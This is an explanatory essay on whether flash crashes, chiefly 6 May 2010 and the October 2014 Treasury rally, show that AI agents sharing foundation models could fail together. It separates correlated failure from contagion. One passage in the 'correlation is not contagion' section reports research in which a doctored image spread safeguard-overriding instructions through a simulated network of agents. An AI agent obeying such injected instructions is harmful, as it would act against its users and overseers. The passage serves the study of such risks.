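# Flash crashes as evidence about correlated failure among AI agents

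## What is a flash crash, and why is it cited in arguments about AI agents?

A flash crash is a very fast, large fall in a market price that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. A flash rally is an equally sudden rise that also mostly reverses. The best-known case was on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in one afternoon. Similar episodes followed in US government bonds in 2014 and in the British pound in 2016. Computer programs did much of the trading in all three.

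Businesses and individuals are handing tasks to AI agents, many of which run on the same few AI models. Some economists, regulators and AI researchers worry that such agents could all go wrong at once, and they cite flash crashes as a preview. Whether the crashes support that worry depends on what happens inside a market when a price collapses.

### How a sale empties the order book

Most modern exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of all the waiting offers to buy and to sell, sorted by price. Imagine a share that trades at about $50. The cheapest offer to sell stands at $50.01, and the waiting buy orders look like this (the numbers are invented):

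| Price offered | Shares wanted | Who placed the orders |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 1,000 | Market makers |
| $49.99 | 1,500 | Market makers |
| $49.98 | 2,000 | Market makers |
| $49.90 | 500 | Slower investors |
| $49.50 | 500 | Slower investors |
| $48.00 | 1,000 | Slower investors |
| $45.00 | 2,000 | Slower investors |

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell a share, and earns the gap between the two prices, here one cent a share. Market makers would rather resell a share than hold it. Many are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. The slower investors might be pension funds or private savers who have left orders to buy well below the current price in case it falls that far.

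Now someone sells 4,000 shares at whatever price buyers will pay. If every buy order stays in place, the seller sells 1,000 shares at $50.00, 1,500 at $49.99, and 1,500 of the 2,000 wanted at $49.98. The price has dropped two cents. Market depth is the quantity of orders waiting near the current price, and price impact is how far a given sale moves the price. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and on these numbers the share is quite liquid.

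But the owner of a buy order can cancel it at any moment before a trade happens. Suppose the first 1,000 shares sell at $50.00 and the market makers' programs then detect unusually heavy selling. The market makers now own shares they would rather not hold, the seller may know something they don't, and more selling may be coming, so they cancel their remaining orders for 3,500 shares. The other 3,000 shares of the sale go to slower investors: 500 at $49.90, 500 at $49.50, 1,000 at $48.00 and 1,000 at $45.00. The last trade is 10% below the starting price, which means the sale has moved the price 250 times as far as it would have if the market makers had kept their orders in place.

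Nothing about the company has changed. Fund managers who thought the share was worth $50 see it at $45, spend a few minutes checking that there is no bad news, and start to buy. The market makers return once buying and selling look balanced again, and the price climbs back to nearly $50.

The fall can get worse if shareholders have left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. A holder of 1,000 shares with a stop at $48.00 would sell when buyers are already scarce and use up the last buy orders at $45.00, leaving the next seller with no buyer. In this pattern, called feedback selling, a price fall triggers sales, which push the price down further and trigger more sales.

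The size of the fall also depends a good deal on whether the market makers leave together. If half of their remaining orders had stayed in the book, the last trade would have been at $48.00, a fall of 4% instead of 10%.

### From trading programs to AI agents

The programs in this example do one narrow job by fixed rules. An AI agent has more latitude because it uses an AI model, now usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the user sets the goal and the system works out the means. The system can call on software tools or other AI systems, and it acts directly, for instance by making a payment.

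The agent is built on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that many different products and agents use. Training a frontier model costs so much that few organisations can do it. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting supply chain, in which a developer trains the model, one or more intermediate companies adapt it for a particular use, and a firm such as a bank deploys it. Two banks can therefore buy agents from competing suppliers and end up with the same model. They may also share flaws that neither bank knows about, because companies further up the chain often do not pass on what they know about a model's risks.

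Economists and computer scientists use the term "monoculture" for a population of agents that depends on one model or a few similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can kill a whole field of near-identical plants. They fear correlated failure, in which many agents make the same harmful error at about the same time. Independent errors tend to cancel. If one trader pays too much and another sells too cheaply, the market price hardly moves, but correlated errors all push it in the same direction.

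### The four premises

People who cite flash crashes as a warning about AI agents seldom spell the argument out. It needs four premises.

1. Automated traders have amplified shocks, so that prices moved much further than the original trade or piece of news would have moved them.
2. They did so because they acted alike.
3. AI agents that share a foundation model will act alike.
4. The mechanism that did the damage in markets carries over to other places where people deploy agents.

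Any one of these can be false while the others are true. For example, automated systems can amplify a disturbance without being very similar. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. This feedback loop involved only two programs and did not require them to share a design. The crash in the order book also came from a combination of quite different actions by the seller and the market makers.

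Agents on a shared model might also behave differently, because their owners give them different instructions, information and things to protect. Or they might behave very much alike, even though similarity had little to do with past crashes. The danger would then be real, but the 2010 crash would not be good evidence for it.

Flash crashes are also a poor model for some agent failures outside markets. Every trade in a share feeds into one price, and everyone who trades the share reacts to that price. Much of what agents do has no shared signal like this. If a thousand accounting agents misread the same invoice format, they make a thousand wrong payments, but no wrong payment makes the next one larger. The failures are correlated, but they don't amplify each other as trades do in a flash crash.

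### Correlation is not contagion

Agents can fail in large numbers in two ways, which people who use the phrase "AI flash crash" tend to confuse. In a correlated failure, the agents err together because they share something, such as a model, a data source or a rule. In contagion, one agent's failure causes another's, and the agents need not have anything in common. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the same event with every link between the agents cut. If the failure was correlated, all of the agents would still have failed, whereas contagion would have stopped at the agent that failed first.

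Real cases mix correlated failure with errors that spread from one agent to another. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes an earnings report from the ride-hailing company Lyft that contained a typo. It forecast that a measure of the company's profitability would rise by 500 basis points (five percentage points) instead of 50. Trading algorithms quickly bought the stock, and its price rose 60% in after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake. The typo was a common shock, a single event that reaches many agents at once. Programs that bought because they read the wrong number failed by correlation, while any that bought because the price was already climbing picked up the error from the others, and a reader can't distinguish the two groups from a price chart.

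Hammond and colleagues discuss error propagation and correlated failures separately. Under "error propagation" they report a small experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the model could answer ten factual questions about the original article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each version inherited the mistakes of the one before, which is a simple form of contagion. Under "homogeneity and correlated failures" they argue that many agents will probably run on a few similar foundation models, and share their blind spots, biases and security holes, because only well-resourced organisations can build the leading ones. They add that overlapping training data could make separate models more alike. This part is an inference from how the industry works, and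 they offer no experiment to test it. They note that developers want their models to be widely used, which supports the inference, but that new entrants have lately built competitive models more cheaply, which weakens it.

Similarity among agents can also speed up contagion. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which one doctored image, introduced into a simulated network of up to a million agents, triggered instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards and spread through their routine exchanges. Such an attack spreads most easily among agents that share the same weaknesses.

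Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* presents the other extreme in an openly fictional account of a disaster in July 2028. A bug takes down a large internet provider, so its customers' agents rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock the newcomers out. Firms switch on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities start rolling blackouts. The article compares this to a market flash crash, yet the agents in it are "of all different kinds" and each does what its owner intended. The failure spreads entirely by contagion, so running every agent on a different model would not have prevented it.

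### Where the argument came from

The monoculture argument predates current AI agents and did not start with flash crashes. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) wrote about the software that banks and their regulators use to measure risk in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*. They expected AI to favour "standardised best-of-breed models that closely resemble each other", and so to increase monoculture and procyclicality, the tendency of finance to inflate booms and deepen slumps. They argued that differences in people's views and aims dampen a shock, while similarity amplifies it.

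They were worried about dangers that build up unseen over years, as in the run-up to 2008, rather than sudden falls in share prices. They pointed out that the crash of October 1987, when US shares lost about 23% in a day, did practically no harm to the wider economy. Applying their argument to an event that lasts minutes is a stretch.

Two years later, in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the same three economists, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), attributed the sameness to regulation that pushes firms into similar activities, standard methods of risk management, and improvement itself. If there is one best way to estimate a risk, firms become more alike as they get better at it. This claim is more troubling than the one about shared models, because it implies that firms with entirely separate AI systems could still converge.

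Gensler and Bailey's *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) shifted the argument to the models and their suppliers. Gary Gensler was then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lily Bailey was his research assistant. They warned that broad adoption of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, which trains large neural networks on data, might over time increase "uniformity, interconnectedness, and regulatory gaps". Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* explains their reasoning that models built on the same datasets would probably make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep". Standardised chatbots that give investment advice could also lead customers across a whole market into the same decisions, which is perhaps the closest the paper comes to today's agents. Gensler and Bailey saw the workforce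 as another source of uniformity. They observed that few people can build such models and that those people tend to have similar backgrounds, in a passage quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). They presented their argument as a hypothesis, using the words "We hypothesize", which Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* quotes.

The idea reached a much larger audience once Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (Gensler, 2024), a speech at Yale that Columbia Law School (2024) republished in part, he said thousands of financial firms would build on "but a handful of base models upstream". These are foundation models in roughly the current sense of the term. Gensler expected this dependence to cause herding, because firms would get similar signals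 from the same model, and network interconnectedness. Herding roughly corresponds to correlation and interconnectedness to contagion, although dependence on a common supplier can produce either.

Others, including Frazier, linked Gensler's prediction to flash crashes. Frazier argues that the prediction has "arguably already nearly happened" and cites 2010 and 2016 as the near misses. Frazier uses the 2010 crash to support a warning about correlation, but the fit is looser than it looks because Frazier's account describes contagion, in which a few algorithms misread the market and other programs responded to their selling.

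Hammond and colleagues are more cautious. They present the 2010 crash mainly as a feedback loop and acknowledge later research which found that high-frequency algorithms contributed to it but did not cause it. They discuss the connection to foundation models in a footnote, and only conditionally. Synchronised agents can destabilise a market if they follow similar strategies and signals, they write, and the problem might grow if "only a handful of frontier models" made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. They also extend the concern about unstable interactions to power grids and battlefields. Their survey therefore contains all four premises, but they do not claim to have established the whole chain.

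The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the monoculture will last. In a reply that Frazier reports, he concedes that reliance on a few models could set off selling spirals, but he expects the number of models to grow and trading strategies to diversify with it, because firms with distinctive models should earn more for their clients. Danielsson (2026) is skeptical of this in a set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*. Freely downloadable models have narrowed the gap with the leading ones, but developers train them on much the same data, so more models may not bring much more variety.

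Danielsson now connects monoculture to flash crashes directly: "When they all sell, no one is on the other side". This explanation fits the order book above. But the slides also describe the opposite case, in which an AI system that judges a shock to be minor will hold its position and may even buy, which steadies the market. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could either worsen or dampen a crisis, depending on the severity of the shock, the objectives people give the systems and how the systems respond to one another. If the market makers' programs had all been equally inclined to keep their orders in place, the sale of 4,000 shares would have lowered the price by two cents.

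## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what part did trading algorithms play?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost nearly 1,000 points in less than half an hour and then regained most of them. The index had never fallen by so many points within a day. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated jointly. Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

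The final report remains the basic account of the day. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 *Journal of Finance* study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its narrative at length. The staff relied partly on an early draft of that study's analysis when they wrote the report, so agreement between the two should not count as independent confirmation.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Before the crash, bad news about European government debt had pushed up the cost of insuring against a Greek default, and nervous investors were moving into safer assets. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a significant but not extraordinary down day until shortly after 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. Liquidity was thinning by then.

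The crash began in the E-Mini S&P 500, a futures contract, which is an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date. The E-Mini tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and traders settle it in cash. One contract was worth a little over $50,000. Investors use E-Minis to bet on the whole US stock market or to insure against a fall in it, and market news tends to move their price first.

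At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It owned shares and wanted protection, since a seller of futures gains when the market falls. The staff did not name the group, but an Associated Press source identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The group used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position in this contract since the start of the year.

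At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders, other market makers and longer-term investors all bought, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and at the same moment sold the individual shares in the index, or sold SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds those shares and itself trades like a single share. Each of these trades moved selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

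High-frequency traders then reached the limit of what they were willing to hold. According to the final report, they sold about 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 to shrink the positions they had just built up. Over the same three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of all trading, mostly without changing their combined position. The working version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) calculates that near the bottom, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined position changed by only about 200. They were largely selling to one another, which the paper calls the "hot potato" effect.

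By 2:45:28 the fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen 5.1% since 2:32. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of that morning's buy-side depth.

At that point a safety device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-Mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. The device suspends trading if the next trade would set off waiting stop-loss orders that could move the price more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

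Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then climbed 6.4% by 3:08, almost back to where it had started. The value of US companies can't have changed much during the five-second pause, so the recovery fits the view that the market had briefly run short of buyers. It is harder to say that the pause itself brought them back, because we don't know what would have happened without it. The recovery did not begin because the fund group's program stopped selling, since the program kept selling as the price rose and finished at around 2:51.

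### Why the seller sped up

Trading volume can overstate how much selling the market can absorb. This is a weakness in a program that aims for 9% of volume, even though it looks cautious because it sells little when the market is quiet and more when the market is busy. If a pension fund buys 100 contracts and keeps them, volume rises by 100 and the market has absorbed 100 contracts. If the same 100 contracts pass through ten trading programs in turn, volume rises by 1,000, but the last program is still trying to sell them.

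The program's own sales feed into this count. Suppose other people trade *B* contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and that each contract it sells changes hands another *k* times within the minute. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, its sales in the next minute will be:

0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *k*) × *s*)

If *B* is 10,000 and buyers keep what they buy (*k* = 0), the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. With five further trades per contract it settles at about 1,960, and with eight at about 4,740. Once *k* passes roughly ten, it never settles, because each minute's sales generate enough volume to make the next minute's sales larger, until the order is complete. These figures are invented, and real traders would not keep passing contracts along at a constant rate, but the feedback loop follows from the program's instruction.

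The sale ran far faster than its 9% target would have implied on a normal day. Over the previous three days, an average of about 2.4 million contracts had traded per 405-minute session, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that rate, selling 75,000 contracts would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes, but on 6 May it took about nineteen minutes. The final report also describes an earlier sale of similar size by the same fund group, which combined manual trading with several programs and took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, and no crash followed.

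It is less certain how much of the acceleration came from high-frequency traders. Albert Kyle, who co-wrote the study, argues in his slides (Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*) that hot-potato volume made the fund group's program sell faster and so "probably" increased its effect on the price. Given the program's rule, he must be right about the direction of the effect. But the burst of 27,000 contracts came in the last fifteen seconds before the pause, and a program that looks back over a full minute would have responded to most of that volume only after trading resumed, when the price was rising. The heavy trading between 2:41 and 2:44 is more likely to have sped up the sale while the price was falling. Arbitrageurs and frightened investors were also trading heavily, so not all of the volume came from high-frequency traders.

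*SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints part of the final report, in which the staff warn that high trading volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are volatile. During the crash, trading per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, while buy orders were running out.

### How the fall reached shares and funds

The worst prices of the day were in individual shares and ETFs, and some came after the futures had begun to recover. Arbitrageurs had spread the selling from the futures to these securities. A fall of about 5% became a collapse in some of them because many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy them had stopped doing so.

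Many trading firms had their own rules that paused their software if prices moved too far or the firm's losses or positions grew too large. People there then tried to work out what was going on. They had reason to suspect their data were wrong, since a fall of this size had no obvious cause. The staff did not think delays in market data were a main cause of the crash, but found that doubts about the data affected what traders did. According to the final report, some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, others offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some switched to manual trading and could then keep up with only a few of the securities they usually handled.

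One such withdrawal would hardly have mattered, the staff wrote, but "a liquidity crisis can develop if many market participants withdraw at the same time". Only stub quotes remained in the order books of some securities. Exchange rules required certain market makers always to display a price at which they would buy and one at which they would sell. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by posting stub quotes, offering to buy at a cent and to sell at an absurdly high price, assuming that no order would ever reach either. On 6 May some orders did, and shares in sound companies traded for a cent. The final report records other trades at prices as high as $100,000.

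Many of the sell orders that hit these quotes came from private investors. Some had left stop-loss orders, which are meant to limit a loss but can only do so if someone is willing to buy near the stop price.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. But the CFTC and SEC staffs calculated in May that about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. ETFs made up around 70% of the securities whose prices fell by 60% or more. In May the staffs were considering several explanations for this. The firms that make markets in ETFs may have been unable to protect themselves by trading the underlying shares, and institutions may have been selling ETFs to get out of the whole market quickly. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, because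 it was slow to respond.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, cancelled the trades that were more than 60% away from a reference price. An investor who had sold at 55% below that price was stuck with the trade. The process was opaque, and traders told the staff that this kind of uncertainty affected their willingness to buy during a crash. A firm that buys a collapsing share and immediately sells it elsewhere at a higher price has made a safe profit, unless an exchange later cancels only the purchase. In that case the firm owes shares it does not have. The prospect of cancellations therefore gave firms another reason not to buy when the market most needed buyers.

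The overall fall was too small to trigger the circuit breakers that could have halted the whole US stock market. Regulators later changed these circuit breakers and several other rules.

### What high-frequency traders did differently, and what they did as usual

Public anger settled on high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues were able to test the charge because they had the exchange's own records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides, the time to the nearest second, and a marker for which side had traded against an order already in the book. They sorted the accounts by how they traded, since no one in this market has an official role such as designated market maker. The working version of the study gives these numbers for 6 May:

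| Class | What puts an account in it | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active of the accounts that buy and sell all day while holding very little | 16 |
| Market makers | The other accounts that trade this way | 179 |
| Fundamental sellers | By the end of the day, net sales of at least 15% of the account's volume | 1,276 |
| Fundamental buyers | By the end of the day, net purchases of at least 15% of the account's volume | 1,263 |
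| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs | 5,808 |
| Small traders | Fewer than ten contracts in the day | 6,880 |

The researchers classified accounts as high-frequency traders or market makers by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so that an account that behaved differently on 6 May would stay in its class and the change would be visible.

High-frequency traders and market makers held few contracts compared with the 75,000 that the fund group was selling. High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 on any of the four days, and market makers never more than about 1,500. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought, and fundamental buyers bought 49,665 more than they sold. Opportunistic traders took nearly all of the difference, while high-frequency traders, market makers and small traders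 together took only about 2,500 contracts.

The 35,000 contracts the fund group sold as the price fell were about two-fifths of fundamental sellers' net sales in that period, so other investors sold more than it did. Fundamental sellers sold another 110,177 contracts net during the recovery, but the price rose because fundamental buyers had arrived and bought almost exactly as many.

The researchers tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour during the crash. They estimated how second-by-second changes in the group's holdings related to price changes in the same second and the previous twenty seconds in normal trading, then checked whether that relationship differed during the crash. While the price was falling, it did not differ significantly for high-frequency traders, but it did for market makers. In the published article, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the most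 active traders did not significantly change how they managed their holdings in response to the selling.

That does not quite clear high-frequency traders of blame, though it is sometimes taken to. They normally traded in the direction the price was already moving. From 3 to 5 May, market makers tended to buy in seconds when the price was falling, as in textbook accounts, whereas high-frequency traders tended to sell. High-frequency traders were also very good at taking the last orders available at a price just before it changed. They accounted for 34% of all selling into waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the price dropped a step. On a calm day this only brings forward, by a fraction of a second, a small move that was going to happen anyway, but on 6 May each drop was followed by another.

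In the 2014 revision of their working paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published article, however, avoids causal claims because holdings and prices affect each other. It reports that the traders' sale of about 2,000 contracts coincided with a further significant fall in the price.

The study's tables support this caution, because high-frequency traders were less prominent on 6 May than usual. Their share of all trading fell from 34% to 29%, and their share of the last 100 contracts sold before a downward price step fell from 55% to 39%. Opportunistic traders accounted for much of the difference.

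The study also has limitations. It covers only completed trades, so a firm that cancelled its buy orders and left the market would appear only as a firm that traded less. The test tracks the combined holdings of sixteen accounts, which don't change when one of them sells to another, so it can't detect hot-potato trading. The authors acknowledge that other researchers are unlikely ever to check the results, because the account records are confidential.

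### What remains in dispute

Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Later researchers have mostly argued about which of the other factors mattered.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the fund group's trades and argue that the link between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery, as Kirilenko and colleagues report. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together because both track the same index, which lets a seller of futures draw on buyers in both markets. If arbitrageurs stop, the futures market has to absorb the selling alone. This fits the finding that opportunistic traders were taking most of the excess, because the futures price would then have depended heavily on those traders staying in the market. Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the fund group's orders were market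 orders, which trade at once at the best price available. This contradicts the data company Nanex, which had argued that the group never traded against waiting buy orders and only left offers for others to accept.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara think the warning signs appeared hours before the crash. They call order flow "toxic" when market makers keep losing money by trading with people who know more than they do. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block was buying and how much was selling, and averages the imbalance. They found abnormal VPIN levels during those hours. On this account, market makers had good reason to leave, and the market was already failing when the fund group's order arrived.

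Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, VPIN reached its record after the crash and predicted volatility poorly, and what predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and his co-authors defended the measure in a rejoinder. Their broader point, that market makers retreat when they expect to lose money, does not depend on VPIN, but the claim that anyone could have seen this crash coming requires a measure that peaks beforehand.

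In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the market on 6 May 2010 and many other days. Sarao had used spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. According to the CFTC, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them with it. Other traders saw what looked like heavy supply and lowered their own prices. The program ran for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of orders in the book. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

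Sarao's plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not how the spoofing affected prices that afternoon. His orders were worth about a twentieth of the fund group's sale, and because they never traded, they used up no buy orders. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the full order book, including cancelled orders, and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, a large and badly executed sale in a fragile market. Sarao may have weakened the market somewhat beforehand, but it is hard to conclude much more from the evidence.

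### Did the machines amplify the shock because they were alike?

The 2010 crash is good evidence for the first premise of the argument about AI agents, that automated traders have amplified shocks. The same fund group had sold as many contracts before without a crash, and prices returned to nearly their old level within 36 minutes, which would have been unlikely if real news had caused the fall. Automation contributed at several points, but no one has reliably measured how much of the fall each accounts for.

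The second premise, that the algorithms did so because they acted alike, is much weaker. The fund group's program mattered a great deal, but it was dangerous because of its own design. It sold without regard to price, and would have done so even if every other program in the market had been different from it. A simple price limit would have slowed or stopped it.

The best evidence for similarity comes from the high-frequency traders, who all kept their holdings small and, when those holdings filled up, tried to sell at the same time, often to each other. But Kirilenko and colleagues put accounts in this class because they held little and traded often, so the resemblance is partly a result of how the accounts were chosen. It does not show whether the firms used similar code or forecasts. Firms with entirely separate software would still have had a reason to keep their holdings small, since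 holding a falling asset is expensive for anyone. In their working paper, the researchers describe a cascade among "unrelated trading algorithms".

Many firms withdrew from shares and ETFs at nearly the same moment, each to protect itself, because prices everywhere were falling at once. This withdrawal looks most like the failure that people fear from AI agents, but it was contagion more than correlated failure in the strict sense, because most firms would have had no reason to stop if they had been cut off from the others' trades. Greater variety in the firms' software would not necessarily have kept the buyers in the market. Their pause rules already relied on "different combinations of market signals", in the staff's words, and the fall was large enough to set off many of them.

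## What did the 2014 Treasury rally and the 2016 fall in sterling add?

The 2010 crash showed that automated traders can amplify a shock, but it did not show that they did so because they were alike. Researchers can examine that question again in two later episodes. US government bonds jumped in price and fell back on 15 October 2014, and the British pound fell sharply and mostly recovered on 7 October 2016. Both markets are among the largest and most liquid in the world, and regulators later obtained records of how different kinds of firm had traded.

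### Twelve minutes in US Treasuries

The US government borrows by selling Treasury securities, most of which pay fixed sums on fixed dates. Because the payments don't change, a buyer who pays more for them earns a lower return, or yield. If a security will pay $102 in a year, a buyer earns 2% by paying $100 for it and just under 1% by paying $101. Prices therefore rise when yields fall, which is why the 2014 episode is called a flash rally even though charts of the yield show a plunge. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

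The main account of the 2014 rally is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), which staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC wrote together. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year Treasury note moved within a 37-basis-point range but ended the day only 6 basis points below the previous close. The daily range had been wider only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

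The only notable news on 15 October was that US retail sales were slightly weaker than economists expected. The figures came out at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, and the ten-year yield fell 11 basis points in the next 25 minutes. The staff calculated from the previous two years that a surprise of this size would normally lower the yield by about 2 basis points. Investors were already nervous about the world economy, and many funds that had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates were closing those bets, which probably pushed yields down further.

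None of this explains the sharper move an hour later. Shortly after 9:33 the yield fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in a little over six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99% in about five. The staff found no news behind either move. A fall of 16 basis points raises the price of a ten-year note by roughly 1.4%. Many shares move that much on an ordinary day, but the Treasury market had no recent precedent for such a large fall and recovery in yields within minutes without an obvious cause.

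Market depth had been shrinking since soon after the retail figures came out. Between 9:30 and 9:45 it was about 20% of its average for the same 15 minutes earlier in the year, while trading volume was six to ten times its usual level. Heavy trading therefore coincided with a shortage of waiting orders, as it had in 2010.

The staff found no counterpart to the mutual fund group's 2010 sale. Near the start of the rally, two orders bought 3,000 and 2,100 ten-year futures contracts, worth about $300 million and $210 million. Orders of that size were common and did not seem to move the price much by themselves, but new sell orders did not fully replace those they had used up. Stop-loss orders on the futures exchange played little part. No group of firms changed its overall position enough to account for the price's rise and fall, and the staff found no single cause in the data.

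### Programs on both sides of the trade

The staff sorted firms mainly by their legal status and business. Bank dealers trade with clients and make markets, partly by hand. Principal trading firms trade with their own money, almost entirely through automated programs. They overlap with high-frequency traders, a term the staff avoided because they could not define it clearly. Kirilenko and colleagues had grouped the 2010 accounts by how they traded, which guaranteed some similarity within each group. Sorting by legal status and business reduces that problem.

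Bank dealers protected themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. For brief periods they had few or no sell orders in the cash market, where people trade the securities themselves instead of futures. The automated principal trading firms protected themselves by offering much smaller quantities, though they kept the gap narrow. These firms normally supply most of the orders near the current price, so their cutback accounted for most of the lost depth. They still supplied about 80% of the depth that remained at the three best price levels in the cash market while prices were rising.

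As prices rose, principal trading firms sold heavily through orders they had left in the book. At the same time, they bought heavily by accepting other traders' sell orders, so the group's combined position hardly changed.

A market maker that had sold more than it wanted might produce this pattern by buying some back. The staff tested that explanation by examining individual algorithms. Most of the aggressive buying added to positions that already stood to gain from rising prices, so it was unlikely to be market makers covering their sales. Some algorithms were making markets while others traded in the direction of the price, and the staff concluded that they used "more than one type" of strategy.

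The spread of behaviour across firms points the same way. In the ten-year note, some principal trading firms accepted an existing order in only about 17% of their trades, while others did so in about 67%. (These are the 5th and 95th percentiles.)

Sometimes the programs on the two sides belonged to the same firm. A firm may run one program that posts orders and another that looks for orders to accept, and the two can trade with each other. While prices were rising, this self-trading made up 14.9% of all trading in the ten-year note and 11.5% in its futures, compared with 5.6% and 2.7% on a set of ordinary days in April 2014. It also accounted for almost a fifth of the excess of buyer-initiated trades in the cash market, so part of the apparent rush to buy consisted of firms buying from themselves. The staff could not tell whether this affected prices.

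All this fits poorly with an explanation based on identical programs trading in the same direction. The market-making programs probably helped to keep trading continuous. Prices did not jump with no trades in between, and the trading platforms did not have to cancel any trades. This somewhat supports the idea that variety among programs dampens a shock, although variety did not prevent the sharp price move and its reversal.

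Variety among firms may also matter less than it seems, because ten of the 37 principal trading firms in the cash market accounted for 94% of the group's volume. By the usual index of concentration, the group's trading was as concentrated as if five equal-sized firms had done all of it. A change in one or two large firms' programs could therefore remove many of the orders from the order book, even if every firm used a different design.

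The firms did see some of the same information. Futures traders could see orders only at the ten nearest prices on each side of the market. At about 9:39, after prices had risen sharply, some large sell orders at more distant prices came into view, and prices began to fall at about the same time. Most of those orders never traded. Programs that read the visible order book may all have taken them as a sign of heavy supply, but the staff established only that the orders appeared at about the time prices turned. If the orders did change the programs' behaviour, a common signal ended the rally.

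A slowdown at the futures exchange may have been another common signal. At 9:34 a few firms that traded very little that day cancelled a very large number of orders far from the current price, and the exchange's computers took longer to process everyone's messages. Some firms' programs monitor such delays and adjust to them. The staff could not establish that the slowdown affected the price either.

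### Did the cash market fail first?

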